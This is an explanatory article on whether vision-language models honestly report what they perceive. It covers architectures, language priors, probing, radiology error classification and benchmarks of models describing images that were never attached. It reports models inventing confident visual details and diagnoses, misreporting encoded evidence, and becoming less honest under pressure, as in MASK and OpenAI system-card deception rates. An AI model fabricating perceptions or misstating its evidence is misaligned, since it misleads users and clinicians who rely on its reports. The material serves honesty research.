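# Honest reporting of what a vision-language model perceives

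## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what an honest report is

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, transcribe documents, read charts and answer questions about medical scans. The output usually includes claims about the image, such as that a dog is lying on the grass, a bill comes to 40 dollars or a traffic light is red. Some of these claims are false. The best-known error is object hallucination, in which the model reports an object that isn't in the image.

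Whether a model reports honestly on what it perceives depends on how its answer relates to the visual information inside it, so counting false claims is not enough to judge honesty. A model can answer correctly without having taken the answer from the image, or answer wrongly even though the right evidence was available inside it. Here, "perceives" means only that researchers can find visual information about the image inside the model, and it implies nothing about experience.

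### From pixels to words

Most current vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a small connecting module and a language model. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) describes this layout for its Qwen3-VL family.

The model first cuts the image into small squares called patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096. The vision encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers describing that part of the picture. Averaging neighboring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. A linear projection (one matrix multiplication) then converts the remaining 256 vectors to the length the language model uses for words. The results are called visual tokens.

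By that arithmetic, each visual token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, or about 3,100 in total. The lit lamp of a distant traffic light might cover a hundred of those pixels. The encoder may well preserve the lamp's color, but in a vector that also describes the pole, the sky and part of a truck. Models differ in how much they compress an image. Qwen3-VL merges each block of two by two encoder outputs into one token and also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists token limits from 70 to 1,120 per image, so the same language model can receive the same photograph in coarser or finer detail.

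The language model receives the visual tokens and the question as one sequence. From the visual tokens $Z$ followed by the embedded words of the question, the model $f$ computes the probability of answer $a$, given image $x$ and question $q$. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this as $p(a \mid x, q) = f([Z; \mathrm{emb}(q)])$. The model calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, selects one entry, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Every new word therefore depends on the image, the question and the words already written. After writing "green", for example, the model will tend to add words consistent with it, perhaps that the car may go.

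Lee and colleagues also studied where in the model visual processing happens. They trained only a 50-million-parameter connector between a frozen vision encoder and a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model that had been trained only on text. A simple classifier applied to the connector's output separated an object from its background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03 to that score. In this design, the visual content is nearly complete before it reaches the language model, which mostly translates it into words.

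Some newer models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 instead applies one matrix multiplication to raw image patches, so the language model does the visual processing. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, trained classifiers to name which of 31 concepts an image showed, using the model's internal states at each layer. For Gemma 4, accuracy was 8.4% at the input and 95.5% at layer 21. For Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, accuracy was 94.2% at the input. Where researchers should look for visual evidence therefore depends on the architecture.

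In the common design, the image usually comes before the question, and each position in the sequence can draw only on earlier positions. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the visual tokens therefore carry information only from the image, whatever the question is.

### Training and the language prior

Training shapes what the model does with this evidence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that accompanies images. Qwen first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then the whole model in three further stages, on about 2.1 trillion tokens in all. An earlier Qwen model rewrote many of the captions from the web, drawing on the text that originally came with each picture. A caption made this way can mention things that were in the text but aren't visible in the picture, although Qwen filtered its data heavily. Instruction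 tuning then teaches the model what an answer looks like, using example prompts with good responses, about 1.2 million of them for Qwen3-VL. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and training favors those that score well. Qwen uses this stage partly to remove "strong but flawed knowledge priors" left behind by instruction tuning. The exercises include counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading difficult clock faces.

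The scoring rule used in training can reward guessing. Lee and colleagues gave responses to pictured mathematics problems a quarter point for correct format, a quarter for including some reasoning and half a point for the right answer. Under that rule, a response admitting that the picture is illegible scores the same as a wrong guess and lower than a correct one. Google DeepMind, by contrast, included training data that encourages hedging and refusals, and reports better factuality scores with no loss on other measures.

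All this text gives the model a language prior, meaning what it would expect the answer to be from the text alone. The prior can be strong. On MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with pictures, Lee and colleagues' system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. Random guessing gives 12.2%, so the system kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed.

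A model can reasonably rely on expectation when it reads an image. Suppose a question mentions that traffic is flowing through the junction, so that the text alone makes "green" four times as likely as "red", while the blurred lamp in the image favors red by three to one. Multiplying the two gives odds of four to three for green, so an ideal reader would also lean toward green. The model errs when it gives expectation more weight than the quality of the image warrants, or when it does not disclose how little the image contributed to its answer.

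In one experiment, the prior had a real but modest effect on the colors models reported from clear images. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recolored objects in photographs to produce purple bananas and green stop signs, then asked six models for the color, either naming the object ("the banana") or not ("the object"). Naming it lowered the probability of reporting the color shown by 0.04 to 0.09, but the models still reported the altered color on 64 to 79% of clean images. As the researchers drained the color from the photographs, the prior's relative influence grew in five of the six models.

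*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) documents the opposite failure. Five models had to answer from general knowledge while looking at a picture that contradicted it, and their accuracy fell from 86–96% to 17.7–55.7% because they reported what the picture showed. These models therefore don't generally ignore their input, and priors cause errors under particular conditions. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes one of them: where the prior was very strong, five models gave worse final answers even after correctly answering every preliminary question about the visual evidence. Rewording the text without changing its visual content could change the final decision. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), summarizing related work, reports that priors help with high-level reasoning but often mislead on tasks that depend on perception.

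### One traffic light, four reports

Honest reporting involves three separate things: what is in the image, the encoded evidence, and the report. Encoded evidence is information about the image that researchers can recover from the model's internal states. The report is what the model's output asserts.

Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a red traffic light that a model calls green. They call this a representation failure if the model never encoded the red, and a utilization failure if it encoded the red but didn't use it. The answer is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the model's internal states. A probe's evidence is imperfect, because it might detect "red" from the brake lights of waiting cars or miss a signal that the model stores in some other form.

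With the light red throughout, four cases are worth separating:

| Case | Encoded color | Report | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and reported | Red | "The light is red." | Yes | Yes |
| Not encoded, guessed | None | "The light is green." | No | No |
| Encoded but overridden | Red | "The light is green." | No | No |
| Not encoded, admitted | None | "I can't make out the color." | Names no color | Yes |

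Only the first report is both accurate and honest. The guess and the override produce the same sentence but call for different repairs, since a better encoder or a sharper image would help only with the guess. (In the two models that Veikherman and colleagues measured, most errors were overrides.)

Small changes to the example show that a report can be accurate or honest without being both. If the guessing model happens to say "red", its report is accurate but not honest, and an ordinary benchmark scores it as correct. If glare leads the encoder to represent the lamp as green and the model reports green, the report is honest but wrong.

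Not everyone would call the guess dishonest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it. Under this definition, a model with no belief about the color cannot lie about it. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) is stricter. It classes a statement as dishonest if the speaker does not believe it, and it treats content that the speaker's beliefs do not support as false, not as unknown. *MoHoBench* (2025), a test of questions that the image cannot answer, requires an honest model to convey its uncertainty instead of inventing an answer. Most of the 28 models tested did not meet this standard.

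The stricter standard seems right for reports on images, because an unqualified statement about a picture implies that it is based on the picture. An honest report therefore states only what the encoded evidence supports, no more firmly than that evidence allows, and notes when the evidence is missing.

### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

Ren and colleagues show why measuring accuracy is not enough to measure honesty. Using text-only questions, they asked each model about a fact in neutral terms to establish its belief, then asked again in a setting that gave it a reason to say something false. They measured accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the later statement with the belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models in this March 2025 study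 are old by now, but the distinction does not depend on them.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is measured over many answers, and a model can achieve it without looking at the images. If 55% of the traffic lights photographed in a town are red, a model that always answers "red, 55% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't show whether any particular light is red. Calibration still matters to honesty because listeners need to know how much to rely on a claim, but it can't establish where the claim came from.

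### Does a model have a belief to misstate?

The strongest objection to this vocabulary is that honesty requires belief, and a model may not have any. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that it is difficult at best to say what a current language model believes, and that the question may have no determinate answer. Prompts can appear to change what a model believes, so two contradictory statements might each be sincere in its own context. If a model says a traffic light is red when asked plainly, but green in the middle of a story about a driver in a hurry, it is unclear whether it misreported the light or took the story as new information.

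The overridden traffic light strengthens the objection, because the "red" that a probe finds in the middle layers may never reach whatever process determines the answer. Someone whose eyes respond to red light but who sincerely believes the lamp is green is making a mistake rather than being dishonest.

One reply is to define belief operationally, by what it predicts. Ren and colleagues treat a belief as the answer a model gives when nothing pressures it to answer differently, as long as that answer stays consistent across related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record no belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether such a notion has predictive value. They gave each model 16 differently worded prompts about the same case, inferred a single number (the degree of belief) from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.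 For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. The cases concerned kidney disease screening, a party game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. All were in text, so the finding supports the method but doesn't show that it works for images.

When the image comes first in the sequence, the visual tokens stay the same however the question is worded. Researchers can therefore see how the report changes while the encoded evidence stays fixed, which they can't do with text-only questions. For the traffic light, they could ask what color it is, then which lamp is lit, then whether a driver may proceed. If the answers all point to red but the model later captions the light as green, the caption contradicts the model's own behavior, and it is natural to call it a misreport.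 If every answer points to green while a probe reads red, then by the operational test the model does not believe the light is red. Calling its report "not honest" in that case means only that the report departs from the encoded evidence, without implying intent.

Claims based on probes need the same restraint. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) studies what models do with blank images. Some models describe a picture that was never there, yet probes can detect the missing image from the models' internal states almost perfectly. The paper claims no more than that, since a signal that a probe can read may play no part in producing the answer. The operational reply is therefore good enough for measurement but not for assigning blame.

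### Hits, misses and false alarms

Scoring reports also requires a few terms from the study of detection. If reports on street photographs are scored for cyclists, a hit is a cyclist who is in both the picture and the report. A miss is a cyclist in the picture whom the report leaves out. A false alarm is a cyclist in the report who is not in the picture, so object hallucination is a kind of false alarm. A correct rejection occurs when the picture has no cyclist and the report mentions none.

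The hit rate is the share of pictures containing the target in which the model reports it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of pictures without the target in which the model still reports it. If 50 photographs contain a cyclist and 50 do not, a model that reports one in 40 of the first group and 10 of the second has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Both rates are needed because a model that always reports a cyclist has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Calling a red light green is both a miss for red and a false alarm for green. Neither rate measures honesty, since a lucky guess also counts as a hit.

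### Why compare with radiology

Radiologists have worked with this problem for decades. They describe an image in a written report, and the doctor who receives it often cannot check the claims against the scan. A biopsy, an operation or a follow-up scan often shows later whether the report was right, but sometimes nobody finds out. Like developers of vision-language models, radiologists therefore need ways to classify errors, to measure how well a reader tells abnormal scans from normal ones separately from how readily the reader says "abnormal", and to decide when a second reader is worthwhile.

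The comparison with a radiologist is weak in several ways. A radiologist has beliefs and professional duties in the ordinary sense, and can explain a decision afterwards with at least some authority. Radiologists also search a scan by moving their eyes across it, and may never look at a small lesion. A vision encoder processes every patch, so it can't miss a detail in quite the same way, although the detail can still be lost when the model compresses the grid. Radiologists train for years on a limited range of images and look for findings that are often rare, while a general-purpose model may be given receipts, street scenes and chest X-rays. People can usually see at once what an everyday photograph shows, so errors are much easier to count than in medicine. Researchers can also examine a model's internals to test what it encoded, whereas they have to infer what a radiologist saw from eye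 movements and from what the radiologist says.

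## How radiologists classify their reading errors

In the late 1940s the radiologist Henry Garland began publishing evidence that experienced colleagues failed to report disease visible on their films. Radiologists had mostly blamed such failures on ignorance, negligence or poor images, according to *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (Burti, Zotti and colleagues, 2026). Garland's best-known figure is a 33% error rate on films that contained an abnormality, measured against the consensus of a group of experts.

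The error rate looks much lower in ordinary practice. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian et al., 2019) puts it at about 4% of examinations, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) gives a range of 3 to 5%. A low overall rate is compatible with a high miss rate on abnormal scans, because ordinary practice also includes many normal ones. If one examination in eight is abnormal, a radiologist who misses a third of the abnormal ones and makes no errors on the rest has an overall error rate of about 4%. With a billion examinations a year worldwide, a 4% rate means 40 million errors.

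Better scanners have not solved the problem. A 1999 study found that radiologists had missed 19% of lung cancers on chest X-rays. The missed tumors had a median diameter of 16 millimeters, and the median delay in diagnosis was 472 days. In 2010, three experienced radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, half of which they had reported themselves. They had major disagreements with colleagues' reports on 26% of scans and with their own earlier reports on 32%.

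These numbers depend on who decides what counts as an error. A biopsy or autopsy sometimes shows whether a reading was wrong, but the usual standard is the opinion of other radiologists, and Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" where competent readers could reasonably differ. Hindsight also affects these judgments. In a 1993 study, reviewers looked at old mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did. Hindsight can also bias anyone who judges a model's answer while looking at the correct one.

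### Missed findings and misread findings

Radiologists most commonly classify reading errors as perceptual or cognitive. In a perceptual error, the radiologist does not notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. In a cognitive error, the radiologist notices the abnormality but misjudges what it means, for example by mistaking a tumor for an old scar. Brady attributes 60 to 80% of errors to perception and 20 to 40% to cognition.

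Finer classifications came from hospital conferences where radiologists discuss cases that went wrong. In 1992 Renfrew and co-authors sorted 182 such cases from a US teaching hospital. The largest groups were under-reading (missing an abnormality) and faulty reasoning, which included misinterpretation and over-reading. Complacency, lack of knowledge and poor communication accounted for fewer cases. Waite and colleagues attribute 43% of the 182 cases to false negative or false positive readings.

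Kim and Mansfield expanded the scheme to twelve classes in 2014. They used 1,269 errors from 656 examinations, collected over eight years at a US Army medical center. The table gives the shares that Brady lists. Its definitions follow *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021).

| Class | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
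| Under-reading | A visible abnormality went unreported | 42% |
| Satisfaction of search | After one finding, the radiologist missed another | 22% |
| Faulty reasoning | The radiologist attributed a finding to the wrong cause | 9% |
| Location | The abnormality lay at the edge of the area of interest or outside it | 7% |
| Satisfaction of report | The radiologist trusted an earlier report too much | 6% |
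| Prior examination | The radiologist did not consult earlier scans | 5% |
| History | The clinical history was wrong or incomplete | 2% |
| Poor communication | A correct report did not get through to the referring doctor | 0.08% |
| Over-reading | The radiologist gave a finding too much weight | Within the remaining 7% |
| Lack of knowledge | The radiologist saw a finding but did not know what it was | Within the remaining 7% |
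| Technique | The scan was poor or of the wrong type | Within the remaining 7% |
| Complication | An invasive procedure harmed the patient | Within the remaining 7% |

The list mixes descriptions of what happened with guesses about why. "Under-reading", which accounts for 42% of the errors, covers misses with no identifiable cause. Another 42% fall into five classes (satisfaction of search, location, satisfaction of report, prior examination and history) for which the reviewers thought they could name a cause. Missed diagnoses therefore make up 84% of the errors. The reviewers inferred even the named causes from circumstances. In a case of satisfaction of search, they knew that the scan contained another finding, but nobody observed the radiologist losing interest after reporting it.

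False alarms are rare in this collection because Kim and Mansfield studied examinations with a delayed diagnosis, and a false alarm seldom delays diagnosis. By contrast, Brady quotes false-positive rates of up to 61% in screening mammography. The proportions in the table therefore can't be applied to vision-language models, whose best-known error is a false alarm.

Some of the classes carry over to models. Satisfaction of report resembles a model's reliance on its language prior, since in both cases text creates a false expectation that persists despite the image. Onder and colleagues describe a man with a history of cancer of the larynx, whose follow-up neck scans also showed the tops of his lungs. Each report mentioned harmless scarring there. Radiologists trusted the earlier reports and repeatedly missed a nodule growing inside the scarred area until it was large. A biopsy showed that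 it was lung cancer.

### What eye tracking adds

Calling a miss "perceptual" makes a claim about its cause that the radiologist's report alone can't support. A radiologist who never looked at a nodule and one who studied it and decided it was harmless may write the same normal report. Waite and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists usually call all such omissions perceptual because clinics and most studies don't track eye movements.

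In the late 1970s Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kundel and Nodine classified the misses. If the radiologist's gaze never rested within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (about 3 centimeters at a viewing distance of 60 centimeters), they recorded a search error. If it rested there for less than 600 milliseconds, they recorded a recognition error, on the theory that the radiologist had failed to pick the nodule out from the background. If it rested there longer, they recorded a decision error, in which the radiologist noticed the nodule and then dismissed it.

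About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, report similar proportions in various later studies. They suspect that search errors are more common in CT, where a radiologist scrolls through hundreds of slices. In one study radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, although that portion contained 75% of the nodules.

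If missed findings make up 60 to 80% of all errors, but only 55% of misses are search or recognition errors, then strictly perceptual errors are about 33 to 44% of the total. That makes them a minority, not the majority they are in the two-class scheme. This estimate is rough and combines figures from different studies.

The 600-millisecond cut-off is the weak point, because looking time varies continuously and no single value cleanly separates failing to recognize an abnormality from considering and dismissing it. Waite and colleagues give thresholds from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the type of scan, so a 700-millisecond look could fall into either class.

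Other evidence suggests that recognition can happen much faster. In experiments described by Wu and Wolfe, radiologists saw chest X-rays for just 200 milliseconds and still classified about 70% correctly. In a follow-up with varied viewing times, performance stopped improving after about 240 milliseconds. A radiologist could therefore recognize a nodule and reject it within 400 milliseconds, and Kundel and Nodine's rule would label this a recognition error. The opposite mislabeling is also possible. According to Brunyé and colleagues, people look longer at regions that are hard to process, so some of the 45% may come from readers who stared at a nodule without recognizing it.

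Search and recognition are also hard to separate, because people see more than the point they are looking at. In another experiment, radiologists who viewed mammograms briefly did better than chance at telling abnormal cases from normal ones, but not at locating the abnormality.

The classes of error are useful because they suggest different remedies. In 1990 Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed radiologists the places where they had looked for a long time without marking anything, and this improved their readings. We would expect this if many missed nodules had already caught the reader's attention. Later studies of eye-movement feedback in other settings found little benefit.

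A decision error corresponds loosely to a utilization failure in a vision-language model, where the model encodes the evidence but does not use it. Search and recognition errors correspond loosely to representation failures.

### Sorting a model's errors

Two groups have nevertheless tried to classify the errors of vision-language models on medical images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, four board-certified radiologists and four trainees on 50 difficult cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case had a single clear diagnosis that a specialist could reach from the image alone. Every participant and model gave one diagnosis per case, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The researchers ran each model three times through its public website in August 2025.

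The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, OpenAI's o3 23%, xAI's Grok-4 12% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 1%. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average response time from 10 to 66 seconds but its score only from 25 to 26%.

Newer models soon did better on the same cases. In November 2025 the same laboratory reported, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. There were only 50 cases, so the model's six-point lead over the trainees in the web test was a difference of three cases.

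A second version, from 2026, has 200 cases and also asks for a confidence rating. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, human experts scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the experts. Much of the gap in scores therefore came from how confident the models were in their wrong answers.

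Radiologists and cognitive psychologists classified the errors in the original test by reading the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. They adapted Kim and Mansfield's scheme, dropping classes that need a patient history, an earlier scan or a conversation with another doctor. Datta and colleagues illustrate the six remaining types with errors by GPT-5.

| Type | Case | What GPT-5 wrote |
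|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | A ureter ballooning into the bladder | No mention of the ballooning |
| Over-detection | The same scan | Multiple cysts in both kidneys, which were normal |
| Mislocalization | A cyst in the right atrium of the heart | A cyst somewhere in the middle of the chest |
| Misinterpretation | A dislocated joint between collarbone and shoulder blade | A raised collarbone, then a diagnosis of shoulder dislocation |
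| Premature closure | Joubert's syndrome, a malformation of the brain | A different brainstem disease, based on a single sign |
| Findings-summary discordance | An abnormal chest X-ray | Signs of over-inflated lungs, then a verdict of "normal" |

Datta and colleagues classify the first three types as perceptual, the next two as interpretive and the last as a communication failure. They write that under-detection was especially common, but give no counts for any type.

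*Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents Neural-MedBench, a neurology test with 200 tasks based on 120 cases, which combine brain scans with patient records and clinical notes. On the most direct diagnoses, GPT-5 was right on its first attempt 36.7% of the time, against 40.0% for senior physicians. On complex cases, the figures were 28.3% and 35.5%. GPT-5 scored higher than the physicians in multi-turn consultations, with 19.5% against 15.0%.

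Two neurologists independently sorted 100 randomly chosen wrong answers by their main cause and settled disagreements by discussion:

- In 51% of the answers, the model had observed the right features but drawn the wrong conclusion (reasoning failure).
- In 27%, it had missed or misread a visual feature (perceptual failure).
- In 13%, it had described findings that were not there (visual hallucination).
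- In 9%, it had lacked the medical knowledge needed for the diagnosis (knowledge gap).

Jing and colleagues conclude that reasoning limits these models more than perception does, but the counts support this less firmly than it sounds. Datta and colleagues treat invented findings as perceptual errors, which would raise the perceptual share to 40%. The 51% figure is based on 100 answers, so it has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The benchmark also favors diseases that show up clearly on scans, such as strokes and tumors, so the models have fewer chances to miss something subtle.

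### Inferring the cause from the text

A deeper problem is that both classifications use what a model writes as evidence of what it took from the image. A model can write things it did not get from the image and leave out things it did.

When GPT-5 did not mention the ballooning ureter, its encoder may have lost the detail, or the detail may have been encoded but had no effect on the answer. Either way, the omission is labeled "under-detection" and so counts as a "perceptual error", just as a radiologist's omission counts as perceptual when nobody has tracked their eye movements. The same ambiguity arises when a model calls the red traffic light green.

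*From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) builds this assumption into an automatic procedure. A language model receives a question, another model's answer and the correct answer, and judges whether the other model's answer contains a perception error. The prompt lists wrong colors, misidentified objects, wrong positions, wrong counts and misread text as perception errors, so the green light always counts as one, regardless of what the model encoded.

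Conversely, a finding that appears in the text may not have come from the image. The neurologists recorded a reasoning failure when the model had "correctly observed features", but the models in Neural-MedBench also received clinical notes. A model given notes about sudden weakness on one side of the body can write that the scan shows signs of a stroke without getting this from the scan. Hong and Quan's blank-image tests showed that a fluent description is weak evidence that a model saw what it describes. The 51% might be too high, because it includes findings taken from the notes. It might also be too low, because some of the failures classed as perceptual may involve evidence that the model encoded and then misused.

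The neurologists agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they read the same text in the same way, but it doesn't remove the doubt, because two people can agree on a wrong interpretation, as Burti and colleagues warn about second readers in general.

People's reports of where they looked are also unreliable. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, volunteers studied a scene for three seconds and then marked twelve places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. A model's written reasoning might be more informative than these reports, but that claim needs evidence.

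The reasoning text is still more useful than the final answer alone. In one case from Datta and colleagues, a foot scan showed two abnormal connections between bones. GPT-5 identified both in its reasoning but named only one in its diagnosis, probably because the prompt required a single diagnosis. From the diagnosis alone, it would look as if GPT-5 had missed the other connection. Since reading the reasoning can change how an error is classified, reading the model's internal states might change it again.

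For now, it is safest to treat labels such as "under-detection" and "over-detection" as descriptions of how the report differs from the image, without assuming a cause. Researchers can narrow down the cause by giving the model the correct findings in words and asking for the diagnosis again. If it now answers correctly, its medical reasoning was probably adequate, and it failed to get the findings from the image into the answer. To learn whether the model had encoded those findings in the first place, researchers need a probe. Because a probe's accuracy is a matter of degree, they must also decide how accurate it has to be before a finding counts as encoded.

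## Describing images that were never supplied

The cleanest test of honest reporting is to ask a model about an image without attaching one. The model has no image to encode, so researchers know without a probe that any visual detail in its answer came from somewhere else. An honest model has to point out that the image is missing. The same situation often arises by accident, when an upload fails or a program forwards the question without the file.

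*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) defines a mirage as an answer that describes nonexistent visual input without expressing uncertainty or presenting the description as hypothetical. This differs from ordinary hallucination, in which the model gets details wrong in an image it received. A mirage can still contain the right answer to the original question.

### How often models describe missing images

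To measure how often models describe images they were never given, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and birds to circuit diagrams and handwriting. They sent each question with no image and no further instructions. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they answered with confident visual descriptions more than 60% of the time.

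The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. Evaluations often instruct models to base all statements on the visual evidence, which presupposes that there is some. When the researchers added this instruction, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' consumer apps than through the API, but this advantage disappeared once the prompt mentioned an attachment.

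The scoring is looser than the definition. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The count included bare answers that described nothing and left out invented descriptions that were slightly hedged. The 60% figure is therefore approximate, though the examples clearly show that the behavior is common.

In medicine, the invented content leaned toward disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each. Every prompt listed one attachment, but nothing was attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent answers, but the diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most common.

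This result covers one model, and the prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which encourages the model to name a disease. Models can also give false reassurance. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 answered a question about a missing chest X-ray with a structured report listing no abnormalities, which would be more dangerous for a patient with pneumonia than an invented diagnosis.

### OpenAI's test with missing charts

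OpenAI ran a similar test by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the older model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the thinking version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with missing images, so the test resembled the model's training.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 four months later, reports how often each model attempted an answer:

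| Prompt | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |

These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier 9%, because the GPT-5 card counted deceptive responses and this one counts attempted answers. But the rates clearly rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. OpenAI attributes the rise partly to prompts such as "Only output an integer", where GPT-5.2 followed the format instead of declining. That would explain why the rate was so much higher under strict rules, but it doesn't explain the increase from 34.1% to 54% under lenient ones.

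If a prompt asks about a chart that was never supplied and allows only an integer as the answer, the model has to either break the format to report the missing chart or invent a number. Developers can avoid this by including a code for "no image" in the format.

Over the same period, the rate of deception in OpenAI's sample of production traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. When OpenAI disabled a browsing tool instead of removing an image, the two models had nearly the same deception rate (9.4% for GPT-5.1, 9.1% for GPT-5.2). A model can therefore become more honest in general, or stay equally honest about a broken tool, while becoming worse at reporting that an image is missing.

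OpenAI's later results emphasize other tests. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception by having the model continue conversations sampled from ordinary use. The section on deceiving users in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers misleading statements about coding work and failures to admit that a search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed the search test ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5.2 results suggest that this improvement may not carry over to missing images.

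### Benchmark scores without the images

If models answer questions about absent images, some of those answers will be right. Asadi and colleagues measured how many. They ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames, and defined the mirage score as

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones toward the top. The prompts still referred to an image, and those for the multiple-choice medical and academic tests included the instruction that the model "MUST select exactly one answer". The scores therefore measure how well a model can answer from text alone. They are weaker evidence about honesty, because the model had little opportunity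 to decline.

The mirage score also exaggerates what the text contributes, because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses randomly without them gets a mirage score of 62.5%, even though it gained nothing from the text. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a mirage score of 67%. Random guessing would score 20%, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the mirage score to about 53%.

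Asadi and colleagues also state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but their own counts for individual models include exceptions. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 37 points. Its gain from images was also larger than its accuracy without them on MedXpertQA-MM.

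Their most striking result concerns ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They took a text-only 3-billion-parameter model, released about nine months before the benchmark, and trained it on 100,000 of the questions and answers without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, though the radiologists didn't have 100,000 examples from which to learn how the questions were written. The result is strong evidence that the text of the questions contains clues to the answers, but it doesn't establish that frontier models use those clues.

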